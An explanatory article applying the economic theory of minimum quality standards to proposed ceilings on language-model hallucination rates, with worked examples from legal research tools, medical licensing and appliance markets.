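# Minimum quality standards and domain-specific ceilings on LLM hallucination rates

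## What would a ceiling on hallucination rates try to correct?

A ceiling on hallucination rates is a proposed legal limit on how often a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, may present falsehoods as fact. A domain-specific ceiling would vary with the field of use, so it would be stricter for a tool that gives medical advice than for one that helps people brainstorm. *Maximum Hallucination Standards for Domain-Specific Large Language Models* (Lu, 2025) makes an economic case for such limits. They are a form of minimum quality standard, a rule that forbids anyone to sell a product below some level of quality. Economists have analysed these standards since the 1970s, using examples such as medical licences, household appliances and cars, and have found several reasons why a market might need them. These reasons do not all support the same rule.

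### Why language models state falsehoods

A language model learns by predicting the next word in huge amounts of text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that this text has no labels marking statements as true or false, so the model can only pick up patterns. Spelling mistakes disappear as models grow because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays don't. A model asked for an obscure person's birthday may well produce a date anyway, since a date usually comes next in such a sentence. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the research paper behind OpenAI's explanation, reports a test using Adam Kalai's own birthday. DeepSeek-V3 was told to answer only if it knew, and in three attempts it gave three different wrong dates.

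A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a language model presents as fact. "Unsupported" matters in fields like law, where a model can cite a real case for something the case does not say.

Some hallucinations have a statistical cause. Kalai and colleagues show that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model should get at least a fifth of birthday questions wrong after its first stage of training. Developers then train the model further, and could in principle teach it to abstain, which means declining to answer or saying "I don't know". But most of the tests they use to compare models give one point for a right answer and none for abstention, so a model that guesses scores better than one that abstains.

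The hallucination rate (H) is the share of answers that contain a hallucination. It means little unless the report of it specifies which answers are counted. OpenAI reported that on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, its 2025 model gpt-5-thinking-mini gave wrong answers to 26% of all questions, compared with 75% for the slightly older o4-mini. As a share of the questions each model attempted, the rates were 54% and 76%. The gap was wider in the first comparison partly because gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52% of the questions.

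### What a lower rate costs

The more careful model left 52% of the questions unanswered and gave slightly fewer right answers overall (22%, against 24%). A model that replied "I don't know" to everything would never hallucinate, but it would be useless. Lu calls hallucinations an inherent feature that developers can reduce but never eliminate, while OpenAI lists their inevitability among the common misconceptions because a model can always abstain. The two positions are closer than they sound, since a model can reach a rate of zero but does so by leaving questions unanswered.

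Other ways of lowering the rate take money or time. A developer can train the model longer on better data, connect it to a search engine, run a second check on each answer, or hire people to review the output. Searching and checking also make the user wait. Lowering the rate may also narrow the range of valid statements the model produces. Kalai and colleagues point to theoretical work showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training text must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full variety of valid ones.

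Lu assumes that each further cut in the hallucination rate costs more than the one before, so that going from 2% of answers to 1% costs more than going from 20% to 19%. This seems a fair guess, though individual techniques could break the pattern. If it is right, the best rate is usually above zero, and the fact that models hallucinate does not by itself show that the market has failed. Advocates of a ceiling have to show that something keeps buyers and sellers from reaching the best rate on their own.

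### A limit on defects is a floor under quality

If we measure a tool's quality by the share of its answers that are free of hallucinations, a 5% ceiling on the hallucination rate is the same as a 95% floor on quality. This is why the theory of minimum quality standards applies to hallucination ceilings.

A minimum quality standard limits how bad a product may be, not how good. Under a 5% ceiling on hallucination rates, one firm may sell a tool that hallucinates in 4.9% of answers and another a tool that hallucinates in 1%, at whatever prices they can get. Lu distinguishes the ceiling from a mandate, which is stricter and would require every product for a given domain to have the same rate. In Lu's analysis, the mandate is the ideal and the ceiling is the more realistic version.

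The floor also covers only one aspect of quality. A tool can be slow, expensive or evasive and still comply. Being evasive is one of the easier ways to comply if the regulator counts a refusal as an answer without a hallucination.

### Four reasons a market might supply too many hallucinations

Legal research is a convenient example because its errors leave a public record. In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Hicks (2026) reports in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that courts worldwide have since issued more than 2,000 decisions involving AI-fabricated material, most of them concerning people representing themselves. The count comes from a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris whom Robert (2026) profiled in the ABA Journal article *Meet the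 researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*.

Two thousand decisions can't establish a hallucination rate, because nobody counts the filings in which the tool made no mistake or the mistakes that no judge noticed. Dahl and colleagues measured rates for older models, and found in 2024 that general chatbots hallucinated on 58% (GPT-4) to 88% (Llama 2) of questions about federal court cases. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), which cites those figures, says models have improved greatly since then, but notes that prominent law firms were still filing hallucinated material in April 2026.

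In an invented example, a careful legal research tool hallucinates in 5% of answers and a careless one in 15%. The careful tool costs its vendor $60 a month more per customer. A buyer who fully understood the stakes would pay $10 a month for each percentage point off the hallucination rate; this amount is the buyer's willingness to pay, w. The ten-point difference is then worth $100 a month to the buyer and costs $60 to provide, so the careful tool should outsell the careless one. There are at least four ways it might not, or the market might produce the wrong hallucination rate even if it did.

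The buyer may be unable to tell the two tools apart. Suppose lawyers know that tools of this kind hallucinate in about 10% of answers on average, and they pay what a 10% tool is worth. Both vendors get the same price, but only the careful one bears the extra $60. If the price does not cover the careful vendor's costs, that vendor leaves, the average worsens and the price drops again. Akerlof (1970) described this spiral in *The Market for "Lemons"* using used cars, where the reward for selling a good car goes mostly to sellers as a group. In *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979), Hayne Leland concluded that a minimum standard would help in a number of cases, though it is generally not the best conceivable remedy.

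Lawyers can learn from experience which AI tools invent cases, because they can look up each citation. But Hicks also describes AI errors that are harder to notice, in which the argument is real but bad for the client. Someone who loses in court may never find out whether the argument or the facts were to blame. This makes the tool what economists call a credence good, a product whose quality the buyer often cannot judge even after using it. *Three Ceilings* (2026), a paper on AI and professional liability, classifies expert services in general as credence goods.

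Suppose instead that every tool carries its true hallucination rate on the label, and every lawyer reads it. Quality can still be too low if only a few firms compete. Some lawyers care more about accuracy than others, so a more accurate tool and a less accurate one can both find customers. The vendor of the less accurate tool could perhaps cut its rate from 15% to 10% for less than the improvement is worth to its customers, yet choose not to, because making the two tools more alike would intensify price competition. *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition* (Ronnen, 1991) analyzes this setting. A minimum standard forces the worse firm to improve. The better firm then improves as well, to regain some distance, but the gap still narrows and prices fall relative to quality. Ronnen assumes that higher quality raises a firm's fixed costs, which do not grow with sales. Training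 an LLM fits that assumption fairly well, but having a human check every answer does not.

A third possibility is that buyers can see the hallucination rate but give it too little weight. Lu represents this with awareness, ρ (rho), the fraction of the harm to themselves that buyers take into account when they choose, which runs from 0 for someone who ignores hallucinations altogether to 1. If ρ is 0.4 in the example, the lawyer treats the ten-point difference as worth $40 when it is worth $100, declines to pay the extra $60 for the careful tool, and ends up $40 worse off than necessary. Strictly, Lu's buyer is a business that picks a general-purpose model to turn into a specialised one. It discovers the full harm once the product is in use, so the product is quite unlike a credence good, whose buyer may never discover the harm.

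Finally, hallucinations may harm people other than the buyer. A judge wastes time looking for an invented case, and the opponent pays a lawyer to look for it too. External harm, ζ (zeta), is the damage that one more percentage point of hallucinations does to others. Take a lawyer who is perfectly informed and perfectly aware but has less at stake, with a willingness to pay of $5 a point. Avoiding ten points is worth $50 to this lawyer, who therefore buys the careless tool and saves $60. If each point also costs courts and opponents $3, the careful tool was worth $80 in total, so the lawyer's choice left everyone together $20 worse off.

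### Which theory assumes what

Discussions of hallucination ceilings can cite Leland, Ronnen and Lu, but only Lu's model contains buyers who underestimate a defect. The other two models therefore do not show that standards protect such buyers, and "imperfect awareness" does not describe the buyers in them. Leland's buyers cannot distinguish one seller from another, but they are right about average quality and pay accordingly. *Regulation of Charlatans in High-Skill Professions* (Berk and van Binsbergen, 2017) summarises Leland's model as one with a fully informed government and consumers who know nothing about the quality of the individual good. Ronnen's buyers choose among qualities that they can see.

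Lu does not claim otherwise. The paper cites neither Leland nor Ronnen. It builds on research about people who misjudge the running costs of appliances and about fuel economy standards for cars. Lu combines underrating with external harm. Ronnen treats external harm as an additional argument for a floor that already improves welfare without it.

The assumptions can contradict one another. A lawyer who knows the average hallucination rate and fully accounts for it in what they will pay is not underestimating it. Different customers of the same tool may still fit different models, because a large firm with a research department is in a very different position from a tenant fighting an eviction alone.

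### Why the reason matters for the rule

If a regulator could publish an accurate hallucination rate for every legal tool, and everybody trusted it, Leland's problem would disappear, because careful vendors could charge for being careful. The blog Healthcare Economist, in a summary of Leland's model, lists certification and labelling among the ideal remedies and notes that Leland turns to standards on the assumption that those remedies cost too much. Michael Metzger, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, likewise found that a lemons market alone does not justify a quality floor.

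Publishing these rates would not stop vendors from differentiating their products, since the buyers in Ronnen's model already have that information. It might help people who underrate hallucinations, if seeing a number on a label changes how much weight they give them. It would not reduce the external harm, because the lawyer with little at stake already knew the rate. The options for addressing that harm are rules that make someone pay for the damage, or a ceiling. Lu prefers a ceiling because market-based instruments may be impractical here.

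A ceiling can also either strengthen or weaken competition. In Ronnen's model, a minimum standard lowers prices relative to quality and brings more consumers into the market. In Berk and van Binsbergen's, it raises prices and leaves consumers worse off, because charlatans cannot acquire the skill they lack and the standard only removes sellers. *The Minimum Safety Standard, Consumers' Information, and Competition* (Marette, 2007) found that a safety standard is compatible with competition when buyers know how safe the products are, but leads to monopoly when they do not. *Certification and minimum quality standards when some consumers are uninformed* (Buehler and Schuett, 2014) found that when only some buyers observe quality, a standard makes products more alike and competition fiercer, much as in Ronnen's model, and that the prospect of fiercer competition may keep a firm from entering.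 Software vendors probably resemble Ronnen's firms more than charlatans, because they can spend money to improve their products. A small vendor that cannot afford to may be excluded just as a charlatan would be.

What a regulator needs to find out before choosing a number also depends on the reason for the ceiling. For Leland's problem, a floor does the most good where buyers care a lot about quality and will not readily go without the product, and where quality is cheap to supply. Lu's ceiling depends on the willingness to pay and the external harm in each domain, which is where the idea of separate limits for law, medicine and brainstorming comes from. Ronnen's argument depends on competition between sellers, so it gives no reason for a ceiling in a domain with a single vendor, however often that vendor's tool hallucinates.

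## When does a quality floor help buyers who cannot tell good sellers from bad?

In the worst case, buyers who cannot judge quality end up buying nothing. Akerlof showed this with a numerical example about used cars. Owners value each car at its quality, which is spread evenly between 0 and 2. Buyers value each car at 1.5 times its quality, so every car ought to change hands, but buyers can't tell the cars apart. If the price is 1, only owners who value their cars at less than 1 will sell, and those cars have an average quality of 0.5. Such a car is worth 0.75 on average to a buyer, which is less than the price. Whatever the price, the average car on sale is worth at most three quarters of it to a buyer, so nobody buys.

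Akerlof thought the same thing might explain why Americans over 65 had such trouble getting medical insurance. There it was the insurer who couldn't judge quality, and raising the premium only drove away the healthier applicants. In a 1956 survey, 63% of people aged 45 to 54 had hospital insurance, against 31% of those over 65. (Lower incomes in old age could account for some of that gap.)

### How a floor can bring good sellers back

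Leland asked whether a licensing requirement could repair a market where buyers cannot judge quality. The blog Healthcare Economist explains Leland's model using doctors. Each doctor has a fixed quality between 0 and 1, which the doctor knows but patients do not. Better doctors could earn more in other jobs, so they need a higher price to stay in medicine. Since patients cannot tell doctors apart, all doctors charge the same price, which depends on their average quality and the number of doctors.

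Doctors leave when the price they are paid falls below what they could earn elsewhere, so the best ones leave first. As in the used-car market, a good doctor who came back would get almost none of the benefit, so too few good doctors practise.

A quality floor removes the worst doctors, which raises average quality. Patients will then pay more, so some better doctors stay. For example, suppose that a doctor of quality q could earn q elsewhere, and that patients will pay 1.5 times the average quality however many doctors there are. Without a floor, nobody practises, for the same reason that nobody sold in the car example.

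If a quality floor bans every doctor below 0.2, the doctors in practice at a price p range in quality from 0.2 to p, and their average is halfway between. Patients pay 1.5 times that average, so p = 1.5 × (0.2 + p)/2, which gives a price of 0.6. For any floor L up to 1/3, the same calculation gives a price of 3L.

Each doctor of quality q who practises creates a surplus of 0.5q, because patients value the care at 1.5q and the doctor gives up q to provide it. The total surplus from doctors with quality between L and 3L is 2L².

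| Floor (L) | Price | Doctors who practise | Average quality | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | None | – | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.020 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.080 |
| 1/3 | 1.00 | 0.33 to 1 | 0.67 | 0.222 |
| 0.5 | 1.13 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.75 | 0.188 |
| 0.8 | 1.35 | 0.8 to 1 | 0.90 | 0.090 |

At a floor of 1/3 the price reaches 1, and even the best doctor stays. A stricter floor attracts no more doctors and only removes some whose work was worth more than it cost, so the surplus falls to 0.188 at a floor of 0.5 even though average quality is still rising. If patients could see quality perfectly, every doctor would practise and the surplus would be 0.25. The best floor, 1/3, therefore recovers almost nine tenths of the surplus lost because patients can't see quality.

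### When any floor does harm

Leland claims that floors help in a number of cases. Healthcare Economist reports a stronger claim, that a small floor always beats none when buyers know nothing about individual sellers. A change to the example shows why Leland's more modest claim is the right one.

Suppose that seeing any doctor is worth 0.6 to a patient, and that each point of quality adds only half a point of value. Without a floor, the price settles at 0.8, doctors of quality up to 0.8 practise, and the total surplus is 0.32. The market still has a lemons problem, because the doctors between 0.8 and 1 leave although their work would be worth more than they could earn elsewhere. But a floor of 0.1 cuts the surplus to about 0.27, and every higher floor cuts it further. The worst doctors were useful to patients and could earn little elsewhere, and removing them raises average quality too little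 to make up for the loss.

A quality floor does the most good when patients care a lot about quality, because removing the worst doctors then raises the price by more. It also helps if patients won't readily go without care, since the shortage of doctors then pushes the price up as well, and if better doctors need only slightly more money than worse ones, since a given price rise then brings in more of them. These three conditions determine how many better doctors replace the ones the regulator has removed. The changed example adds a fourth condition, that low-quality service is worth little to the people who get it. According to Healthcare Economist, medicine probably meets the first two conditions but not the third.

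The fourth condition may be the hardest to judge for an AI tool. A chatbot that sometimes invents cases could help a tenant who would otherwise face an eviction hearing with no advice, or it could leave that tenant worse off. Which of these happens depends on what the tenant would have done without the chatbot and whether the tenant checks the cases.

Everything so far assumes that better sellers have better options elsewhere. Metzger found that when better sellers instead have lower opportunity costs, three of Leland's conclusions no longer hold: that the market generally supplies too little quality, that it always supplies too much output, and that licensing is always desirable. If the best sellers have the least to gain by leaving, a low price drives out the worst sellers first, so a low floor may exclude nobody. Some AI markets might work this way. A legal publisher with a large database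 of cases has few other uses for it, whereas a firm that has only added instructions to a general chatbot could quickly move to another field.

Chambers and Weiss (1990), in *Minimum Quality Standards and Asymmetric Information*, studied a market for oranges in which neither the buyer nor the government can verify quality before someone eats the fruit. They looked for the best policy that would still lead growers to reveal their quality truthfully. Because good oranges cost more to grow, a grower can prove that his fruit is good only by accepting a smaller quota in return for a higher payment. The growers of the worst fruit must therefore produce at least as much as anyone else, so a policy that bans them has to ban everybody. A floor is therefore never part of the best policy, even when some of the fruit is rotten. This result depends on the government being as unable to verify quality as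 the buyer. Leland's model applies when a regulator can test the product, and a regulator who cannot test it would have trouble enforcing a ceiling anyway.

### When skill is scarce

In Leland's model, a higher price attracts better sellers, but in Berk and van Binsbergen's, everyone who has the skill already wants to practise, so a higher price attracts only charlatans, who know they can't deliver the service.

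In this model, each seller produces a noisy signal of skill, something like an exam grade, and buyers pay according to the chance that a person with that grade has the skill. Sellers with very poor grades can't earn enough to make selling worthwhile, so the market sets its own minimum standard. A legal standard matters only if it is stricter. It then removes charlatans, but also skilled people who happened to get a bad grade, so the supply of skill falls and total welfare falls with it.

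Buyers lose too. They were not overpaying before the standard, because the price already reflected the risk of hiring a charlatan. Afterwards they pay more for the lower risk, and more again because fewer sellers compete. In an article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2018), Berk points out that the owners of good used cars bear the cost of the lemons in the market, not the buyers.

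This argument assumes that buyers judge the risk correctly on average, which Lu denies. It also assumes that charlatans are useless but harmless, although Berk and van Binsbergen consider harmful ones in an extension. LLM tools can do harm, since a lawyer who files an invented case is worse off than one who found no case. But Berk and van Binsbergen's warning about noisy grades still applies to any ceiling that relies on a test, because an inaccurate test will reject some good tools.

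### When sellers choose their quality

In these models, each doctor's quality is fixed, but a software company can usually choose how good to make its product. If customers eventually notice the quality, the company's reputation gives it an incentive to make the product well. Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, worked out how large that incentive has to be.

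Suppose an accurate legal tool costs its vendor $1,000 a year per customer, and the worst tool the law allows costs $200. Customers judge each vendor by last year's quality, so a vendor with a good reputation could supply the bad tool for one year at the good tool's price, save $800, and leave the market. The vendor has no reason to do this if the later profit it would give up is worth at least $800 today. At an interest rate of 10%, $80 a year forever is worth that much, so the accurate tool has to sell for at least $1,080. Competition from new vendors keeps the price from rising above that. They have to sell accurate tools at the price of bad ones for a year while they build a reputation, and the $80 premium in later years repays that loss.

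Shapiro writes this as p(q) = c(q) + r[c(q) − c(q₀)], where c(q) is the cost of supplying quality q, q₀ is the lowest legal quality, and r is the interest rate over the time buyers take to find out. A stricter floor reduces the gain from cheating. If the worst legal tool costs $600 to supply instead of $200, cheating saves $400, the premium drops to $40, and the accurate tool sells for $1,040.

The effect is much bigger when defects are hard to notice. If customers have only a one in ten chance each year of discovering a vendor's true quality, the premium in the example rises from $80 to $800. The same floor then saves buyers of the accurate tool $400 a year instead of $40. This suggests a ceiling helps more against a bad but plausible legal argument, which a client may never detect, than against an invented case that anyone can look up.

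The floor hurts customers who were happy with the $200 tool, because they can no longer buy it and the cheapest one now costs $600. Shapiro found that the best floor always excludes some products that some buyers want, while other buyers would like it to be stricter. Nobody in the model is cheated, with or without the floor, so its whole benefit comes from lowering the cost of keeping sellers honest.

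Customers in real markets do get cheated, and this can reverse the result. *Does a Minimum Quality Standard Always Reduce the Price of High Quality Products?* (Panzar and Savage, 2011) models firms whose costs vary unpredictably. Each firm pays some of its costs in advance, then learns how expensive production will be. If production turns out to be expensive, a firm with a good reputation may deliver poor quality at the high price, or shut down for the period. A floor makes cheating less profitable, so more of these high-cost firms shut down. Firms then have to charge more when costs are low to cover the risk of earning nothing when costs are high. Shapiro's effect still pulls the price down, and either effect can be larger. If the price of high quality rises by more than the better average quality is worth to buyers, it may be best to have no floor, even if enforcement is free.

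The exception requires fairly large cost shocks. If a firm incurs 85% of its costs after learning of the shock, cheating is profitable only if those costs can rise at least 18% above average. An AI vendor's computing bill could perhaps rise that much, and the vendor could easily cheat by switching to a cheaper model without telling customers.

### Are AI developers like doctors?

Leland's story about the best sellers leaving doesn't apply directly to AI developers, because they choose their quality, but the underlying problem is the same. If customers can never tell an accurate legal research tool from an inaccurate one, no vendor has any reason to spend the extra $60 a month per customer on accuracy worth $100. A 5% ceiling on the hallucination rate would make every vendor spend it, and each customer's tool would create $40 a month more value than it does now.

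But a ceiling would then be harder to set well than a quality floor in medicine. In the example with doctors, those who practised under a floor of 0.2 had an average quality of 0.4, because some were better than the law required. Vendors who get no reward for quality would all stop at the legal limit, so the regulator would be choosing the hallucination rate for the whole market. Suppose the limit is 3% instead of 5%, and the reduction costs $50 a month per customer but is worth only $20 to each. Every customer's tool then creates $30 less value a month, and no vendor may sell the 5% tool that would have suited these customers better.

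A ceiling on hallucination rates is also less likely to leave buyers without service than a quality floor for doctors. Each doctor can see only so many patients, so removing one reduces the care available. A software vendor can serve many more customers by buying more computing power, so banning a poor tool need not leave anyone without one, provided that a better tool is available at a price they can afford. This weakens the argument from scarce skill. Competition remains a concern, since only a few companies may be able to meet a strict limit. Ronnen's model deals with that case.

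Finally, AI tools carry brand names and sell at different prices, and customers can cancel a subscription that disappoints them. Shapiro's model fits better where customers find the errors. Akerlof's and Leland's assumption of a single price fits best where even experienced users cannot tell which tool is more accurate.

### Standards that sellers write for themselves

Leland also concluded that a profession that sets its own standard will probably set it too high. A high standard keeps some people out, which makes the service scarcer and raises its price. The profession counts its members' gain from the higher price but ignores the loss to patients. Healthcare Economist describes the result as a standard that is usually too high or too low. It could be too low if the profession gives too little weight to how much some patients value quality.

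In the worked example, patients pay exactly what the average doctor is worth to them, so doctors as a group would choose the ideal floor of 1/3. The best doctors would vote for a stricter floor, even though it lowers the total gain. A doctor with a quality of 0.9 earns 0.1 more than in another job when the floor is 1/3, and 0.225 more when it is 0.5. Berk and van Binsbergen find that a trade group acting for skilled workers always wants a standard, and that when skill is very scarce, the group may prefer one so strict that most of its members fail.

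The evidence on licensing is mixed. In *Specialization and Regulation*, Law and Kim (2005) studied the licensing of eleven occupations in the United States and concluded that, at least in the Progressive Era (the early twentieth century), buyers' difficulty in judging quality explains the laws better than industry self-interest does. Carollo, Hicks and colleagues found that both public and private interests influenced which states adopted licensing. In a report for the Federal Trade Commission, Cox and Foster found that licensing frequently raises prices and that many of the restrictions don't appear to improve quality. A licensing law can therefore respond to a real problem and still contain rules that mostly protect existing licence holders.

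AI developers might be tempted to favor either a lax ceiling or a strict one. In Shapiro's model, a stricter floor hurts firms with good reputations because it shrinks the premium they earn. The example vendor's good name is worth $880 per customer when the worst legal tool costs $200, and $440 when it costs $600. A developer in that position would want a lax ceiling, so that customers still have reason to fear unknown brands. One worried mainly about new competitors would want a ceiling that it can meet and they can't. Developers who write the standard may also get to choose the test, and could pick questions their own products already handle well.

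## How do competing firms respond to a quality floor?

Ronnen's case for a floor rests on weak competition, not on buyers who can't judge quality. In the model, two firms each choose a quality and pay a fixed cost that rises with it. Both then set prices, and each buyer picks one product or buys nothing.

### Why the worse product stays bad

In the standard version of the model, a buyer who pays a price p for a product of quality q gains θq − p. θ (theta) measures how much that buyer cares about quality, and buyers' values of θ are spread evenly from 0 to 1. A firm spends q²/2 to develop a product of quality q, and serving one more customer costs it nothing. Quality is measured in money, not as a percentage of accurate answers, so the buyer who cares most about quality, with a θ of 1, would pay up to 0.25 for a product of quality 0.25.

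Call the better product's quality h and the worse one's l. A buyer with θ = (p_h − p_l)/(h − l) finds the two products equally attractive, and a buyer with θ = p_l/l doesn't mind whether to buy the worse product or nothing. These two buyers mark off each firm's customers. If each firm then sets the price that earns it the most, given the other's price, the results are the ones that Chen and Serfes (2011), in *Minimum quality standard regulation under imperfect quality observability*, use:

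p_h = 2h(h − l)/(4h − l) and p_l = l(h − l)/(4h − l)

Both prices include the quality gap h − l as a factor. If the products were equally good, everyone would buy the cheaper one, the firms would undercut each other to a price of zero, and neither would recover its development cost. The firms therefore choose different qualities. Without regulation, the better firm chooses a quality of about 0.253 and charges 0.108, while the worse firm chooses about 0.048 and charges 0.010. About 52% of people buy the better product, 26% buy the worse one and 21% buy neither.

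A small increase in quality is worth about 0.090 per unit to the lower-quality firm's customers as a group and costs the firm only 0.048 per unit. The firm still does not make the increase, because it would lose much of its gain to lower prices.

### What a floor changes

A floor of 0.06 forces the worse firm to improve by about 0.012. The better firm already complies but raises its own quality to about 0.255 in response. The quality gap still shrinks from 0.205 to 0.195, because each further improvement costs more than the last. The better product's price drops from 0.108 to 0.104 even though it has improved.

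The worse product gets slightly more expensive, but its price rises by less than its quality, so a few people who used to go without now buy it, and every buyer is better off.

| Floor | Better product: quality, price | Worse product: quality, price | People who buy | Buyers' surplus | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.253, 0.108 | 0.048, 0.010 | 78.7% | 0.043 | 0.069 |
| 0.06 | 0.255, 0.104 | 0.060, 0.012 | 79.7% | 0.047 | 0.071 |
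| 0.08 | 0.260, 0.097 | 0.080, 0.015 | 81.3% | 0.053 | 0.073 |
| 0.096 | 0.264, 0.092 | 0.096, 0.017 | 82.5% | 0.058 | 0.074 |
| 0.10 | 0.250, 0.125 | none | 50.0% | 0.031 | 0.063 |

More than half of the buyers' gain at a floor of 0.06 comes from the better firm's profit, which falls by 8%. A mild floor can raise the worse firm's profit. Pezzino (2006) explains in *Minimum quality standards with more than two firms under Cournot competition* that the law commits that firm to a higher quality, which the market pays for. In this example, though, the benefit is tiny and disappears once the floor passes about 0.0485. At 0.06, the worse firm earns 6% less than without a floor.

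At a floor of about 0.096 the worse firm only just breaks even, and at 0.10, the last row of the table, it leaves. The survivor raises its price to 0.125, lowers its quality slightly, and sells to half the population instead of four fifths. Buyers end up much worse off than they started. The best floor in the table is only slightly below the worst, so a regulator who doesn't know the firms' costs would be wise to set the floor some way below the level at which the worse firm leaves.

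The better firm may also give its rival a push. Pezzino credits this point to Stefan Lutz: when the floor leaves the worse firm barely breaking even, the better firm can finish it off by *lowering* its own quality a little, which makes the two products closer and price competition fiercer. At a floor of 0.095, the better firm would only have to come down from 0.264 to 0.25. It would then have the market to itself and earn almost twice as much. (This works if it can settle its quality before the rival decides whether to stay.)

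### When quality costs more per customer

In Ronnen's model, firms pay for quality once, but the careful legal research tool in the earlier example cost its vendor an extra $60 a month per customer. *Duopoly and quality standards* (Crampes and Hollander, 1995) models two firms with this kind of per-customer cost.

*Minimum Quality Standards and Collusion* (Ecchia and Lambertini, 1995) finds that the floor still raises total welfare in its model but no longer helps everyone. Unless the floor brings the two products close enough together in quality, only the worse firm's customers gain. The better firm's customers get a better product than before, but its price rises by more than the improvement is worth to them.

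Some people may also stop buying. *Full vs Partial Market Coverage with Minimum Quality Standards* (Ecchia and Lambertini) models a case where each unit costs q² to supply and buyers can go without. If θ again runs from 0 to 1, the best floor raises the lower quality from 0.199 to 0.282, and the share of people who buy falls from 62% to 59%. Buyers as a group still gain about 13%, and total welfare rises by less than 1%. The 3% or 4% who drop out are those who cared least about quality or could least afford it.

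This is roughly what happened with American child care, where better care mostly means more staff per child. *The Impact of Regulations on the Supply and Quality of Care* (Hotz and Xiao, 2005) followed child-care centres through three business censuses between 1987 and 1997 as state rules changed. Stricter rules reduced the number of centres, especially in poorer areas, and raised the share that earned accreditation, apparently more in richer areas. Some of the children who lost places went to carers working from their own homes, whom most states regulate less. A floor that covers only part of a market can therefore move people into the part it doesn't cover.

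### Supply decisions and a third firm

In Ronnen's model, firms compete by setting prices. Valletti (2000), in *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition*, found that a mild floor lowers total welfare when firms instead choose how much to supply and let the market set the price. Firms that have to build capacity in advance compete in roughly this way.

Firms compete less intensely when they choose quantities rather than prices, so the lower-quality firm has less need to differentiate its quality from its rival's. Without a floor, it chooses a quality of about 0.090, almost twice as high as under price competition. The quality gap that a floor can narrow is therefore smaller, and the floor reduces profits by more than buyers gain.

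Adding a third firm also makes a difference. In a 1998 model by Carlo Scarpa, three firms compete on price, and a floor makes the worst firm improve. The middle firm then improves to stay distinct from it, which brings it closer to the best firm. Being the best becomes less profitable, so the best firm cuts its quality. Average quality falls, although buyers still gain from lower prices.

Pezzino calculated the effects of a small floor in each of these markets. The figures below are for each unit of quality added, starting from the worst product on sale:

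| Market | Buyers' gain | Firms' loss | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two firms, competing on price | 0.279 | 0.158 | +0.121 |
| Three firms, competing on price | 0.141 | 0.149 | −0.007 |
| Two firms, competing on quantity | 0.103 | 0.136 | −0.033 |
| Three firms, competing on quantity | 0.048 | 0.076 | −0.028 |

Buyers gain in every row. Whether the floor is worthwhile overall depends on how much the firms lose and whether the regulator counts those losses. Pezzino points out that a government might ignore the profits of foreign firms, in which case most of the negative results turn positive. For instance, if the best of the three price-setting firms is foreign, the net domestic effect rises from −0.007 to +0.108. A country that imports most of its language models therefore has more reason to favor a ceiling than the country that exports them.

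A floor may be worthwhile for other reasons when firms compete on quantity. Napel and Oldehaver (2009), in *A Dynamic Perspective on Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition*, argue that a floor can make collusion harder, which may outweigh the loss Valletti found. Lambertini and Tampieri (2011), in *Minimum Quality Standard Under Cournot Competition and Pollution*, add pollution that grows with total sales, and find that a floor is worthwhile if the pollution does enough harm. The external harm from hallucinations is somewhat different, because a lower hallucination rate would reduce the harm done by each answer. In their model, a better product pollutes as much as a worse one, and the floor helps by slightly reducing sales.

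### When buyers have favourite brands

In all these models, if two products had the same price, everybody would choose the better one. *The Effects of Minimum Quality Standards* (Garella, 2003) assumes that buyers also have brand preferences unrelated to quality. The better firm then responds to a floor by lowering its quality, the opposite of what it does in the other models. Because some buyers stay loyal to each brand, the firms don't need a quality gap to avoid a price war. The better firm's choice of quality depends more on how many customers it can spread its development cost over, and it loses some of them when its rival improves.

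In this model, buyers of the better product lose from the floor, and average quality can fall. This seems relevant to chatbots, because someone who is used to one assistant, or whose employer has built it into the office software, probably won't switch because a rival has become slightly more accurate.

### When firms can miss the standard

Every firm in Ronnen's model complies with the quality standard, but a third of California's nursing homes were still breaking a minimum staffing rule three years after it took effect. Chen and Serfes cite this case and ask what happens when a regulator measures quality with some error and fines each firm in proportion to its measured shortfall.

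A firm far below the floor will almost certainly fail the inspection whether or not the regulator raises the floor a little. A firm just above the floor might pass or fail, so a slightly higher floor gives it a stronger reason to improve than it gives the firm far below. If the floor is already strict, the firm near it may well be the one with the better product. In that case, raising the floor further widens the quality gap between the products, prices rise relative to quality, and some people stop buying.

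In their numerical example, this reversal starts at a floor of about 0.218. The effect is tiny because the fine is so small that the worse firm hardly reacts. With a floor of 0.22, its quality is still just under 0.050. The example shows that a floor can backfire this way, but not that the damage would be large. It also suggests raising the fine instead of the floor, since a 5% higher fine narrows the gap and a higher floor would widen it.

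More accurate inspection can lead firms that comfortably meet the standard to lower their quality. These firms stay above the minimum in case the inspector makes a mistake, and they need less of a margin when mistakes are rarer.

### Do floors slow down innovation?

A floor reduces the profit from having the best product, so it could also reduce the effort firms put into developing one. McCannon (2018), in *Minimum quality standard regulation and entrepreneurial innovation*, found that when innovation may fail, a floor raises the expected quality of the lower-quality product but, under reasonable conditions, lowers that of the higher-quality one. Garella (2004) found that even a floor slightly below the quality of the worst product on the market can weaken the leading firm's incentive to invest in research.

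The evidence from household appliances is more encouraging. In 2007 the United States banned the manufacture of the least efficient clothes washers. *Can Standards Increase Consumer Welfare?* (Chen, Roberts and colleagues, 2012) tracked the prices and sales of individual models and found that efficient washers became cheaper and sold much better. The average washer became more efficient at almost the same price. The study estimates that consumers gained at least 6% to 16% of total sales, and suggests that Ronnen's theory might explain the gain.

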